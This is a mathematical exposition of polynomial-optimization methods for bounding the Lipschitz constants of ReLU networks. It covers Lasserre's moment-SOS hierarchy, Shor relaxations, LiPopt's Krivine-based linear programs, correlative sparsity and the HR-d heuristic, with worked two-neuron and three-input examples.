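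If S is known to lie in the ball of radius √R, adding the constraint R − (x1² + … + xₙ²) ≥ 0 satisfies the condition without changing S. Lasserre (2023) recommends this in *Polynomial Optimization, Certificates of Positivity, and Christoffel Function*. The box formulation for the maximum norm needs no added constraint, because summing its own constraints 1 − t² ≥ 0 and u − u² ≥ 0 already bounds all the variables. The input-linked formulation with unrestricted inputs fails the condition, since its feasible set is unbounded. Chen and colleagues restrict the inputs to a ball of radius 10 for numerical reasons, which also makes the condition hold.

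### Relaxation orders and Lasserre's convergence theorem

Putinar's theorem does not limit the degree of the certificate, but a computer needs a fixed limit. The relaxation of order d uses only identities whose terms have degree at most 2d, and it returns the smallest upper bound λ that they prove. The order must be at least half the degree of p and of each constraint. Order 1 can therefore be used for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers the problem is cubic, so the hierarchy starts at order 2 unless extra variables are added to make the problem quadratic.

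Each order gives a valid bound, since each returned λ either has a proof or is a limit of numbers that have one. The bounds never increase with the order, because an identity available at order d is also available at order d+1. Lasserre proved in 2001 that the bounds converge to the maximum of p over S under the Archimedean condition.

Convergence follows from Putinar's theorem. For any ε > 0, the polynomial (max p + ε) − p is strictly positive on S, so it has a certificate of some finite degree. From the corresponding order onwards, the bound is at most max p + ε.

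This argument does not establish how large the order must be. According to Lasserre, the first estimate of the required degree that grows polynomially with the degree of the polynomial is recent, and earlier estimates grew exponentially. The estimate also depends on how far the polynomial stays above zero, so it grows as ε shrinks.

For almost all choices of coefficients, the hierarchy reaches the maximum at a finite order. Lasserre gives sufficient conditions for this at the maximizers. One is that p must decrease strictly, to second order, in every direction that the active constraints leave free. This condition can fail for network problems. In the box formulation of the two-neuron network, for example, p equals 2 along the whole edge t1 = u1 = u2 = 1, for every t2. A low order can still be exact in such cases, because the conditions are not necessary.

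When every variable is +1 or −1, order n gives the exact maximum of any polynomial p in n variables. Each square equals 1, so any polynomial can be rewritten with no variable raised to a power above 1, and its degree is then at most n. Such polynomials can take any prescribed values on the 2ⁿ sign vectors, so some polynomial r of this form equals the square root of max p − p at every sign vector. The identity max p − p = r² on the sign vectors is a certificate of order n. But order n involves matrices with 2ⁿ rows, so it takes at least as much computation as trying all sign vectors.

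The survey *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* credits Naum Shor (1987) and Yurii Nesterov (2000) with pioneering work. It names Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo as the first to use these ideas systematically in optimization and control with convergence guarantees.

### The same bound through averages

Like a linear program, a semidefinite program has a dual, and the dual of the certificate search can be interpreted in terms of probability. The maximum of p over S equals the largest average of p over all probability distributions on S, because no average can exceed the maximum and a distribution that puts all its weight on one maximizer attains it.

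The average of a polynomial over a distribution is linear in the distribution's moments, which are the averages of the monomials. Treating the moments as the unknowns therefore makes the objective linear. The hard part is then requiring that these unknowns be the moments of some distribution on S.

The relaxation keeps only some necessary conditions for this. Write E[m] for the number that stands in for the average of a monomial m, and extend E to polynomials by adding up terms, with E[1] = 1. Every true distribution on S satisfies

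E[q²] ≥ 0 and E[g·q²] ≥ 0

for every polynomial q and every constraint g ≥ 0. The relaxation of order d imposes these inequalities whenever q² and g·q² have degree at most 2d. The numbers that pass are pseudo-moments, and they may or may not come from a distribution.

Maximizing E[p] over all pseudo-moments gives an upper bound, because the true moments are among them. Applying E to both sides of a certificate also shows how the two programs fit together:

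λ − E[p] = E[σ₀] + E[σ₁g₁] + … + E[σₘgₘ] ≥ 0.

If a certificate proves the bound λ, the average of p under any pseudo-moments of the same order is therefore at most λ. Lasserre notes that the optimal values of the moment and sum-of-squares problems are equal when the constraints include the ball constraint.

In the unit-square example, the order-1 pseudo-moments E[x1] = E[x2] = E[x1²] = E[x2²] = ¼ and E[x1x2] = −⅛ satisfy every condition. No true distribution on the square has these moments, because x1x2 is never negative there. The pseudo-moments attain the bound −⅛, so no certificate of degree 2 can improve it.

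### Moment matrices and localizing matrices

One matrix condition ensures that E[q²] ≥ 0 for all of the infinitely many polynomials q of degree at most d. The moment matrix M of order d has a row and a column for each monomial of degree at most d, and its entry in row a and column b is E[ab]. If c is the vector of coefficients of q, then E[q²] = cᵀMc. Therefore E[q²] ≥ 0 for every q exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue.

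The two-neuron network gives a matrix small enough to write out. Its norm-gradient polynomial is p = t1(u1+u2) + t2(u1−u2), with each t between −1 and 1 and each u between 0 and 1. Substituting s = 2u − 1 lets every variable range from −1 to 1 and gives

p = t1 + ½(t1s1 + t1s2 + t2s1 − t2s2).

Since the maximum over the box occurs at a corner, the constraints can be t1² = t2² = s1² = s2² = 1 without changing it. The first-order moment matrix is

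| | 1 | t1 | t2 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | E[t1] | E[t2] | E[s1] | E[s2] |
| **t1** | E[t1] | E[t1²] | E[t1t2] | E[t1s1] | E[t1s2] |
| **t2** | E[t2] | E[t1t2] | E[t2²] | E[t2s1] | E[t2s2] |
| **s1** | E[s1] | E[t1s1] | E[t2s1] | E[s1²] | E[s1s2] |
| **s2** | E[s2] | E[t1s2] | E[t2s2] | E[s1s2] | E[s2²] |

The four constraints set the diagonal to 1, which leaves ten unknowns. The objective uses five of them, E[t1] and the expectations of the four products of a t with an s.

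Each constraint g ≥ 0 has a localizing matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is E[g·ab]. The rows and columns run over monomials of degree at most d minus half the degree of g (rounded up), so the entries involve only moments of degree at most 2d. This matrix must also have no negative eigenvalues. For an equality constraint g = 0, every entry must be zero.

The constraint that ties a ReLU's derivative u to its input x, (u − ½)x ≥ 0, shows what the larger matrix contributes. At order 1 the localizing matrix is a single number, and the condition is E[ux] ≥ ½E[x]. At order 2 it has more rows, among them those for 1 and u. After simplification with u² = u, these two rows and their columns form the block

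| | 1 | u |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | E[ux] − ½E[x] | ½E[ux] |
| **u** | ½E[ux] | ½E[ux] |

Choosing q = u gives E[ux] ≥ 0, and choosing q = 1 − u gives E[ux] ≥ E[x]. Since ux is the neuron's output y, these are the ReLU inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, taken on average. Order 1 gives only the weaker condition that the average output is at least half the average input.

### Order 1 is the Shor relaxation

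The semidefinite relaxation that gave 1.5 in the earlier three-sign example was a Shor relaxation. For any quadratic problem with quadratic constraints, Shor's method replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ, which makes the objective and all constraints linear. It then requires the matrix with rows (1, xᵀ) and (x, X) to have no negative eigenvalue, which is always true when X = xxᵀ.

Shor's relaxation is the first-order moment relaxation in other notation, as Chen and colleagues point out. The vector x holds the pseudo-moments E[xᵢ], X holds E[xᵢxⱼ], and the bordered matrix is the first-order moment matrix. For a quadratic g, the localizing matrix at order 1 is the single number E[g], so the condition on it is the same linear constraint as in Shor's relaxation.

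The phrase "the Shor bound" is ambiguous unless the text specifies which quadratic problem is relaxed. Latorre and colleagues relax the box formulation, while Chen and colleagues relax the input-linked one, and these relaxations can give different bounds for the same network.

### The two-neuron network at order 1

A symmetric 5-by-5 matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalue is a table of inner products between five unit vectors. Call them e, a1, a2, b1 and b2, for the rows 1, t1, t2, s1 and s2. The Shor relaxation then maximizes

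e·a1 + ½[a1·(b1 + b2) + a2·(b1 − b2)]

over all choices of unit vectors.

The term e·a1 is at most 1, with equality when e = a1. For fixed b1 and b2, the bracket is largest when a1 points along b1 + b2 and a2 along b1 − b2, and it then equals the sum of the lengths of those two vectors. Their squared lengths add up to 2|b1|² + 2|b2|² = 4, so their lengths add up to at most 2√2, and the whole expression is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

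Perpendicular b1 and b2 reach this value, with a1 = e = (b1 + b2)/√2 and a2 = (b1 − b2)/√2. The Shor bound is therefore exactly 1 + √2, about 21% above the true Lipschitz constant of 2.

The matching certificate is

1 + √2 − p = ½(1 − t1)² + (√2/4)(t1 − (s1+s2)/√2)² + (√2/4)(t2 − (s1−s2)/√2)²,

valid when all squares equal 1. Outside the corners, one adds ½(1 − t1²) and √2/4 times each of 1 − t1², 1 − t2², 1 − s1² and 1 − s2². All these multipliers are positive, so the bound also follows directly from the box constraints, without the step to corners.

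Linking the derivatives to the input would not help here. If the input region is a ball around the origin, we can set every pseudo-moment that involves the input to zero and satisfy all the linking constraints at order 1. The other pseudo-moments can then keep the values that give 1 + √2.

The pseudo-moments E[t1s1] = E[t1s2] = E[t2s1] = 1/√2 and E[t2s2] = −1/√2 cannot come from any distribution over signs. For actual signs, one of s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 is zero and the other is ±2, so t1(s1 + s2) + t2(s1 − s2) is at most 2. The pseudo-moments give this expression an average of 2√2.

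### The two-neuron network at order 2

The second-order matrix also has rows for products of two variables, so the squares in a certificate may contain terms such as t1s1. With them, the following identity holds when all squares equal 1:

2 − p = ½(1 − t1)² + ⅛(1 − t1s1 − t1s2 + s1s2)² + ⅛(1 − t2s1 + t2s2 − s1s2)².

The expansion takes a few lines. Since t1² = 1, the term ½(1 − t1)² equals ½(2 − 2t1) = 1 − t1.

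Let A = 1 − t1s1 − t1s2 + s1s2. The squares of its four terms add up to 4. The six products of pairs of terms are −t1s1, −t1s2, s1s2, t1²s1s2, −t1s1²s2 and −t1s1s2². With all squares equal to 1, the last three become s1s2, −t1s2 and −t1s1, so the six add up to −2t1s1 − 2t1s2 + 2s1s2. Each pair counts twice in the square, which gives

A² = 4 − 4t1s1 − 4t1s2 + 4s1s2 = 4A.

The same calculation for B = 1 − t2s1 + t2s2 − s1s2 gives B² = 4B. The right-hand side of the identity is then 1 − t1 + ½A + ½B. The terms s1s2 cancel between A and B, leaving

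2 − t1 − ½(t1s1 + t1s2 + t2s1 − t2s2) = 2 − p.

So p is at most 2, and the order-2 bound equals the true constant because p = 2 at t1 = t2 = s1 = s2 = 1.

The polynomials A and B also factor when the squares equal 1, with A = (1 − t1s1)(1 − t1s2) and B = (1 − t2s1)(1 + t2s2), so each is a product of two nonnegative numbers at any choice of signs. In the three-sign example, 1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 is also nonnegative because it equals ¼(1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3)². This identity lowers the bound from 1.5 at order 1 to the true value 1 at order 2.

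On the moment side, the same squares exclude the pseudo-moments that gave 1 + √2. Since A² = 4A, the condition E[A²] ≥ 0 requires E[A] ≥ 0, that is, 1 − √2 + E[s1s2] ≥ 0. Likewise, E[B²] ≥ 0 requires 1 − √2 − E[s1s2] ≥ 0. E[s1s2] would then have to be both at least 0.414 and at most −0.414. Order 1 imposes neither condition and allows E[s1s2] = 0.

### Rounding errors

A solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so the identity it returns holds only approximately. Magron and Wang mention wrong results that researchers have traced to this inaccuracy. The proof is easy to repair when all variables lie between −1 and 1. Let r be the small polynomial by which the two sides differ. Every monomial is at most 1 in absolute value, so r is at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Adding that sum to λ makes the proof valid, provided the matrices behind the sums of squares have no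 negative eigenvalues.

### Why order 2 is already the practical limit

The moment matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most d. With n variables, there are "n+d choose d" such monomials, and for fixed d this number grows like nᵈ. The table gives the number of rows for the box formulation of networks with one hidden layer, where n is the number of inputs plus the number of neurons.

| Inputs, neurons | n | Rows at order 1 | Rows at order 2 | Rows at order 3 |
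|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 10, 10 | 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 80, 80 | 160 | 161 | 13,041 | 708,561 |
| 784, 500 | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | about 354 million |

The program has one unknown for each monomial of degree at most 2d. For the digit classifier in the last row, order 2 means about 114 billion unknowns and a matrix that would take about 5.5 terabytes to store in double precision.

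Chen and colleagues gave a limit of about 10,000 rows in 2020. The dense order-2 relaxation, which uses all monomials, exceeds this limit even with 80 inputs and 80 neurons, where it has 13,041 rows. Removing the squares, which the constraints fix at 1, would only reduce this to 12,881.

Part of this limit comes from the standard algorithms, interior-point methods. Lasserre describes alternatives that exploit a constant trace, meaning that the diagonal entries of the moment matrix have a fixed sum. Problems whose variables are all 1 or -1 have this property, because each diagonal entry is the average of a squared monomial and so equals 1. The alternatives need less computation per step, but the number of unknowns stays the same.

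Reducing that number requires leaving out most of the monomials. The identity for the two-neuron network uses only 7 of the 15 monomials of degree at most 2. The sparse connections of a larger network give a systematic way to choose which monomials to keep.

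## How do linear programs exploit a network's sparse connections?

The semidefinite hierarchy uses squares to prove that λ − p is nonnegative. A box offers a simpler supply of nonnegative polynomials. If every variable lies between 0 and 1, then each x and each 1 − x is nonnegative, and so is any product of them, such as x1(1 − x2) or x1²(1 − x3). An identity

λ − p = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … , with every weight c ≥ 0 and every h such a product,

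therefore proves that p is at most λ on the whole box.

Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1964 that whenever λ − p is strictly positive on the box, it equals a sum of finitely many of these products with positive weights. The literature also names the result after Gilbert Stengle (1974) and David Handelman (1988), who share the credit for it. Latorre and colleagues built their method, LiPopt, on Krivine's certificate.

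### From products to a linear program

Finding an identity of this kind is a linear program. For a fixed degree k, the unknowns are λ and one weight for each product of at most k factors, where each factor is x or 1 − x for one of the n variables. This gives "2n+k choose k" weights. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds using Bernstein Expansions and Sparse Krivine-Stengle Representations* (2018) gives the same count. Matching coefficients gives one linear equation for each of the "n+k choose k" monomials of degree at most k. The program minimizes λ subject to these equations and to c ≥ 0. It has no eigenvalue condition, and commercial solvers can handle far larger linear programs than semidefinite programs.

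LiPopt-k is the bound at degree k. It never increases as k grows, and it converges to the maximum of p over the box. The degree k must be at least the degree of p, because products with fewer factors cannot reproduce p's highest-degree terms. The minimum is therefore 2 for one hidden layer and 3 for two. Latorre and colleagues call this number the depth, since they count weight matrices.

When coefficients are matched, high powers of 1 − x expand into large binomial coefficients, which make the equations more sensitive to numerical error as k grows. Weisser, Lasserre and Toh (2016), in *Sparse-BSOS*, describe equating the two sides at sample points instead, which can cause its own numerical problems.

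### The two-neuron network at degree 2

For f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), the norm-gradient polynomial is p = t1(u1+u2) + t2(u1−u2). Each u is already between 0 and 1, and z = (t+1)/2 brings each t into the same range. Then 1 + t = 2z and 1 − t = 2(1 − z), so both are allowed factors up to a constant. The program at degree 2 has 45 weights and 15 equations, and this identity solves it:

2 − p = (1−t1)(u1+u2) + (1+t2)(1−u1) + (1−t2)(1−u2).

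The first term on the right expands to u1 + u2 − t1(u1+u2). The other two add up to 2 − u1 − u2 − t2(u1−u2), so all three terms sum to 2 − p. Every factor is nonnegative on the box, so the linear program gives exactly 2, the true Lipschitz constant, while the Shor relaxation gives 1 + √2.

### A network where the Shor relaxation wins

This ordering does not hold in general. Take four inputs and four neurons:

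f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2+x3+x4) + ReLU(x1−x2+x3−x4) + ReLU(x1+x2−x3−x4) + ReLU(x1−x2−x3+x4).

The four weight vectors are linearly independent, so every activation pattern occurs at some input. With the first three neurons on and the last one off, the gradient is (3, 1, 1, −1), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 6.

We can use pseudo-moments, the stand-ins for averages from the semidefinite hierarchy, to find a lower limit on the linear program's bound. In the linear program, they only have to make the average of every listed product nonnegative. We can set the average of each u to ½, the average of each t to 0, and the average of each product of a t and a u to ½ or −½, matching the sign of its coefficient in p. Every product of a t factor and a u factor then has a nonnegative average. For example, u(1 − t) averages ½ − ½ = 0 when the coefficient is positive. The averages of products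 of two different u's or two different t's can be those of independent variables, and the averages of squares can also be chosen to meet the constraints. The average of p is then half the sum of its absolute coefficients. Since p has 16 coefficients of size 1, the bound at degree 2 is at least 8.

The Shor relaxation gives 6. Write s = 2u − 1 for each neuron and let h1, h2, h3 and h4 be the four signed sums s1+s2+s3+s4, s1−s2+s3−s4, s1+s2−s3−s4 and s1−s2−s3+s4. When all squares equal 1,

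6 − p = (1−t1)² + ½[(t1−½h1)² + (t2−½h2)² + (t3−½h3)² + (t4−½h4)²],

because the squares of the four sums add up to 16. So the Shor relaxation is exact on this network, and the linear program overshoots by a third.

The gap between the two bounds grows with the size of the network. Sign patterns like these exist for k inputs and k neurons whenever k is a power of 2. The linear program at degree 2 then gives at least k²/2, and the Shor relaxation gives at most k√k, so for k = 1,024 the linear bound is at least 16 times as large. On random networks, too, either method can give the tighter bound. Latorre and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar bounds at the lowest degree and that LiPopt's were tighter one degree higher. Chen and colleagues obtained tighter bounds from a first-order semidefinite relaxation than from LiPopt-3 on networks with three layers of neurons, counting the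 inputs.

Weisser and colleagues study a hybrid that adds a sum of squares of fixed degree to Krivine's products. With squares of linear expressions and products of degree 2, the hybrid contains both the linear certificate and the Shor certificate for a network with one hidden layer, so its bound is at least as good as either. But it needs a matrix with one more row than there are variables, which LiPopt avoids by using only the products.

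### Exactness at a finite degree

Chen and colleagues write that the linear hierarchy cannot reach the exact value of a continuous problem in finitely many steps. This is true when the maximum lies strictly inside the box. For example, x(1−x) has its maximum ¼ at x = ½. To prove the bound ¼, the program would need ¼ − x(1−x) to equal a sum of products of x and 1 − x with nonnegative coefficients. This difference is zero at x = ½, but every such product is positive there, so no degree gives the exact value. The bound is ½ at degree 2, ⅓ at degree 3 and 0.3 at degree 5.

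For the maximum norm, the norm-gradient polynomial escapes this obstacle, since it is linear in each variable separately and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. Such a polynomial is determined by its values at the corners:

λ − p = sum over all corners v of (λ − p(v)) · (product of xⱼ where vⱼ = 1 and 1 − xⱼ where vⱼ = 0).

If λ is the maximum of p, all the weights λ − p(v) are nonnegative, so the identity is a Krivine certificate of degree n and the hierarchy is exact by degree n. Like order n of the semidefinite hierarchy, degree n is impractical, because the identity has 2ⁿ terms. The two-neuron network has four variables but needs only degree 2.

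### Correlative sparsity

The size of the linear program is the main obstacle. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. A method has to leave out most of these products to go beyond the lowest degree.

The terms of p suggest which products to include. Two neurons in the same layer never appear in the same term, because each path passes through only one neuron per layer. A problem has correlative sparsity if its variables split into overlapping groups, called cliques, such that each term of the objective and each constraint uses variables from a single clique. Each box constraint involves only one variable, so the choice of cliques depends only on the terms of p. A certificate can then use only products whose variables all belong to one clique.

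Hayato Waki, Sunyoung Kim, Masakazu Kojima and Masakazu Muramatsu introduced correlative sparsity for semidefinite relaxations in 2006. *A Perturbed Sums of Squares Theorem for Polynomial Optimization and its Applications* (2013) points out that they did not prove that the bounds still converge. Lasserre proved convergence, also in 2006, under the running intersection property, which requires that the cliques can be ordered so that the variables each clique shares with earlier cliques all lie in a single earlier clique.

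Weisser and colleagues explain the running intersection property in terms of probability. If each clique has a distribution over its variables, and any two cliques agree on the variables they share, the property guarantees that one distribution over all variables reproduces every clique's distribution. One can build it by drawing the variables of the first clique, then going through the others in order and drawing each clique's new variables given those of its variables already drawn. The variables already drawn all lie in a single earlier clique, so they have the joint distribution that the new clique requires. *Finite convergence and minimizer extraction in moment relaxations with correlative sparsity* (Fantuzzi and Fuentes, 2025) gives examples in which the construction fails without the property.

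Weisser and colleagues used Lasserre's sparse sum-of-squares theorem to prove the version of Krivine's certificate that LiPopt needs. They assume that λ − p is strictly positive on the box and subtract an ε small enough to keep it positive. By Lasserre's theorem, λ − p − ε is a sum of polynomials, one per clique, each nonnegative on its clique's own box. Adding an equal share of ε to each polynomial makes them all strictly positive, so Krivine's theorem applies to each one separately. Summing the results gives a certificate for λ − p in which every product uses variables from only one clique.

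### LiPopt step by step

LiPopt obtains the cliques from the network's wiring. Its computation has five steps.

1. Rescale each t to the range from 0 to 1 and multiply out the norm-gradient polynomial to get its coefficients.
2. Draw the computational graph. It has a node for each input coordinate, which stands for the matching entry of t, and a node for each hidden neuron, which stands for its derivative. An arrow joins two nodes in consecutive layers if the weight between them is not zero.
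3. Form one clique for each neuron of the last hidden layer. The clique consists of that neuron and every node from which a directed path leads to it.
4. List the products of at most k factors x and 1 − x whose variables all belong to one clique, and count each product once even if several cliques contain it.
5. Match coefficients and minimize λ over nonnegative weights with a linear-programming solver. Latorre and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial one.

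The cliques cover every term of p because each path through the network ends in exactly one neuron of the last hidden layer. The theorem requires the variables in both the x factors and the 1 − x factors to belong to the clique, so the intersection sign in the fourth step of the published pseudocode should be a union sign.

In the two-neuron network, the cliques are {t1, t2, u1} and {t1, t2, u2}. Their intersection, {t1, t2}, lies in the first clique, so the running intersection property holds. Restricting each product to a single clique removes only the four products that combine a factor of u1 with a factor of u2, leaving 41 of the 45. The identity for the bound 2 uses none of those four, so LiPopt-2 still gives exactly 2.

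### How large the programs are

If the largest clique has s variables and there are m cliques, the number of products is at most of order m·sᵏ. This bound grows only linearly with the number of cliques, which equals the width of the last hidden layer, but as the kth power of the largest clique's size. In the table, n₁ is the number of inputs, n₂ to n_d are the widths of the hidden layers, n is the sum of n₁ to n_d, and d is the number of weight matrices. Latorre and colleagues derive the orders of growth.

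| Network | Variables per clique | Products at degree k |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without using sparsity | n | order nᵏ |
| Fully connected | n₁ + … + n_{d−1} + 1 | order n(n₁ + … + n_{d−1} + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Pruned, at most r incoming weights per neuron | order rᵈ | order n_d·rᵈᵏ |
| Convolutional, 3-by-3 filters, fixed number of channels | order d³ | order n_d·d³ᵏ |

For a fully connected network, every clique contains all the inputs and all the hidden layers but the last, so the cliques save little if the last hidden layer is small compared with the rest. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, they reduce the exact count from 1.57 million to 1.55 million products at degree 2, and from 924 million to 892 million at degree 3. At degree 2, the count can be reduced further by hand, because the argument with pseudo-moments shows that only the 4 × 784 × 100 = 313,600 products of a t factor and a u factor affect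 the bound. LiPopt's cliques include other products too, because they group all the inputs together.

Pruning, which sets the smallest weights of a trained network to zero, can greatly reduce the number of products. If a network has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and pruning leaves each neuron five incoming weights, then a clique contains one neuron of the second hidden layer, at most 5 of the first and at most 25 inputs, for at most 31 variables in all. Each clique has at most 43,680 products at degree 3, so the hundred cliques have at most 4.4 million, compared with 2.2 billion without sparsity. The bound rᵈ in the table is pessimistic because it ignores connections that neurons share.

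In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer before. With 3-by-3 filters and one channel, a neuron in the second hidden layer depends on 9 neurons of the first and on a 5-by-5 patch of the image, so its clique has 35 variables, counting the neuron itself, regardless of image size. Each further layer adds a wider patch, and the clique grows like the volume of a pyramid, which explains the d³. Neighbouring patches overlap heavily, so the sum over cliques counts many products more than once.

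### When the cliques do not overlap properly

In a fully connected network, the running intersection property always holds, because any two cliques share all the layers before the last hidden layer, and the first clique contains all of these. The property can fail when connections are missing. Each LiPopt bound remains valid, since any identity with nonnegative weights proves that its λ is an upper bound on p, no matter which products were chosen. But the bounds may stay above the maximum of p, however high the degree.

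A network with three inputs shows how this happens:

f(x) = ReLU(x1−x2) + ReLU(x2−x3) + ReLU(x3−x1).

This network computes the largest input minus the smallest, so its Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm is 2. The norm-gradient polynomial is u1(t1−t2) + u2(t2−t3) + u3(t3−t1), and its maximum over the box is also 2. LiPopt's cliques are {t1, t2, u1}, {t2, t3, u2} and {t3, t1, u3}. However the cliques are ordered, the last one shares two t variables with the earlier ones, and no single earlier clique contains both.

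Each clique can be given its own distribution. In the first clique, (t1, t2, u1) is (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, 0), each with probability ½, so u1(t1−t2) averages 1. The other two cliques have the corresponding distributions, going round the cycle. Each t is +1 with probability ½ in both of its cliques, so the cliques agree on the distribution of any variable they share. Because these are actual probability distributions within each clique, they satisfy the conditions at every degree, and together they give p an average of 3. No single distribution over all the variables reproduces them, because three signs cannot all differ from one another. LiPopt's bound is therefore at least 3 at every degree, which is 1.5 times the true constant.

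Adding a fourth clique, {t1, t2, t3}, restores running intersection, with the new clique first in the order. At degree 3 two inequalities then prove the bound 2. The first is

u1(t1−t2) ≤ ½(t1−t2) + ½(1−t1t2),

where the right side minus the left equals ½[(1−u1)(1+t1)(1−t2) + u1(1−t1)(1+t2)]. Adding it to its two counterparts gives p ≤ ½(3 − t1t2 − t2t3 − t3t1). The second inequality, which uses the new clique, is

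(1+t1)(1+t2)(1+t3) + (1−t1)(1−t2)(1−t3) = 2 + 2(t1t2 + t2t3 + t3t1) ≥ 0.

So the three products of t's add up to at least −1, and p is at most 2.

Waki and colleagues gave a general procedure for such repairs. It builds a graph that joins two variables whenever they occur in the same term or constraint, then adds edges until every cycle of four or more variables has an edge between two that are not consecutive in the cycle. The maximal groups of mutually joined variables, called maximal cliques, then have the running intersection property. However, the added edges enlarge the cliques, and in the worst case a single clique contains every variable and the method gains nothing from sparsity. Latorre and colleagues mention this procedure as an option but keep the smaller cliques given by the network's connections, and report that the bounds are good enough in practice.

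## How is the semidefinite hierarchy adapted to ReLU networks?

The sparse moment hierarchy also uses cliques to shrink the semidefinite program, replacing the single moment matrix over all variables with one smaller matrix per clique. The input-linked formulation gains little from this, because its constraints tie each ReLU's derivative to the whole input.

### Why the standard sparse hierarchy stalls

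Take one fully connected hidden layer, and let wⱼ and bⱼ be the incoming weights and the bias of neuron j. The constraint that links its derivative uⱼ to the input x is

(uⱼ − ½)(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) ≥ 0,

which contains every coordinate of x. Any clique that covers it must therefore contain the whole input. Chen and colleagues start from cliques that consist of x and one derivative. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, such a clique has 785 variables, and its order-2 moment matrix has 309,291 rows, far above the practical limit of about 10,000.

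Even these cliques are too small, because the objective contains the products tᵢuⱼ and no clique includes t. Chen, Lasserre and the same two colleagues (2021) give the full set in a later paper, *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization*, where they apply the general procedure of Waki and colleagues to a dense layer. One clique contains all inputs and all derivatives, and each tₖ forms another clique with all derivatives. For the two-neuron network, the cliques are {x1, x2, u1, u2}, {u1, u2, t1} and {u1, u2, t2}. For the digit classifier, the largest clique has 1,284 variables and its moment matrix has 826,255 rows at order 2, as many as the box formulation has without sparsity.

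### The nearly sparse remedy

Chen and colleagues call the problem nearly sparse because it becomes sparse once a few constraints are set aside. Their heuristic relaxation of order d, HR-d, treats those constraints separately and has five steps for a network with one hidden layer.

1. Add a variable zⱼ for each neuron's input, with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. The link constraint becomes (uⱼ − ½)zⱼ ≥ 0, which has only two variables.
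2. Form a pair {xᵢ, tᵢ} for each input coordinate and a pair {uⱼ, zⱼ} for each neuron. Every constraint except z = Wx + b now lies within one pair.
3. Impose the moment and localizing matrices of order d on each pair.
4. Add one first-order moment matrix over all the variables.
5. Impose z = Wx + b only at the lowest order, as E[zⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ] = 0 and E[(zⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ)²] = 0.

The full first-order matrix is necessary because no pair contains both variables of the products tᵢuⱼ in the objective, or of products such as xᵢxₖ in the squared equations. For the digit classifier, this matrix has 2,569 rows. At order 2, the 1,284 pairs add matrices of only 6 rows each. Unlike the size of LiPopt's linear program, the size of this program does not depend on the number of zero weights, so it suits fully connected layers.

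Let M be the first-order matrix and c the coefficient vector of zⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ. The second of the lowest-order equations is cᵀMc = 0. Since M is positive semidefinite, Mc = 0, so zⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ averages to zero even after multiplication by any single variable. In particular, E[uⱼzⱼ] = E[uⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)]. Pseudo-moments that satisfy HR-d therefore satisfy the Shor relaxation of the input-linked problem, so HR-d is at least as tight as that relaxation. With one hidden layer, HR-1 and the Shor relaxation give the same bound.

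Order 2 improves on order 1 because the localizing matrices for the pairs {uⱼ, zⱼ} give the averaged ReLU inequalities E[uⱼzⱼ] ≥ 0 and E[uⱼzⱼ] ≥ E[zⱼ], which order 1 lacks.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) for x between −3 and −1. The neuron is always off, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the Shor relaxation gives √3/2, about 0.87. The relaxation requires the constraint linking u to x, (u − ½)x ≥ 0, to hold only on average. It therefore allows a distribution in which u = 1 and x = −1 with probability ¾, and u = 0 and x = −3 with probability ¼. The first case violates the constraint, but the second offsets the violation, since the average of (u − ½)x is −3/8 + 3/8 = 0.

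HR-2 excludes this distribution because it has E[uz] = −¾. To find the new bound, expand a square, using u² = u:

(z + 2 − 2u)² = (z² + 4z + 3) + 1 − 4u − 4uz.

The left side has a nonnegative average. The bracket equals (z + 1)(z + 3), whose average is at most 0, and E[uz] is at least 0, so E[u] is at most ¼. The first-order matrix also gives E[tu]² ≤ E[t²]·E[u²] ≤ ¼, so the bound is at most ½, which is better than 0.87 but still far from 0.

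### Why a higher order may not help

The value of HR-d is a certified upper bound because averages over any true distribution of inputs and directions satisfy all its constraints. HR-d is called "heuristic" because its convergence as d grows is in doubt.

Chen and colleagues sketch why the lowest-order equations should suffice in the limit. Suppose the optimal pseudo-moments converge to the moments of a probability distribution. Under that distribution, the square (zⱼ − wⱼ·x − bⱼ)² has mean zero. Because a square is never negative, z = Wx + b must hold with probability 1, so higher-order versions of the equation would add nothing.

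The argument relies on a single distribution over all the variables, which HR-d does not guarantee. Each matrix that grows with d covers only one pair. Products across pairs, such as tᵢuⱼ, appear only in the first-order matrix, which is the same at every order.

Raising d does not improve the HR-d bound for the two-neuron network on a ball of any radius around the origin. To see this, let x = z = 0 and t1 = 1, let t2 be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each u be 1 with probability (1 + 1/√2)/2, about 0.85. Each pair then has a true distribution that satisfies its constraints at every order. The products across pairs take the values that gave the Shor bound. The first-order matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and the norm-gradient polynomial averages 1 + √2. HR-d therefore gives exactly 1 + √2 for every d, although the true constant is 2 and the full order-2 relaxation reaches it.

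The bound for the single neuron also stays at ½ for every d ≥ 2. Separately, let (u, z) be (1, 0) with probability ¼ and (0, −2) with probability ¾, and let (x, t) be (−1, 1) with probability ¾ and (−3, −1) with probability ¼. Both x and z have mean −1.5 and mean square 3, and the first-order matrix compares only these two moments. So z can take the value 0, which lies outside the interval, and E[tu] can be ½.

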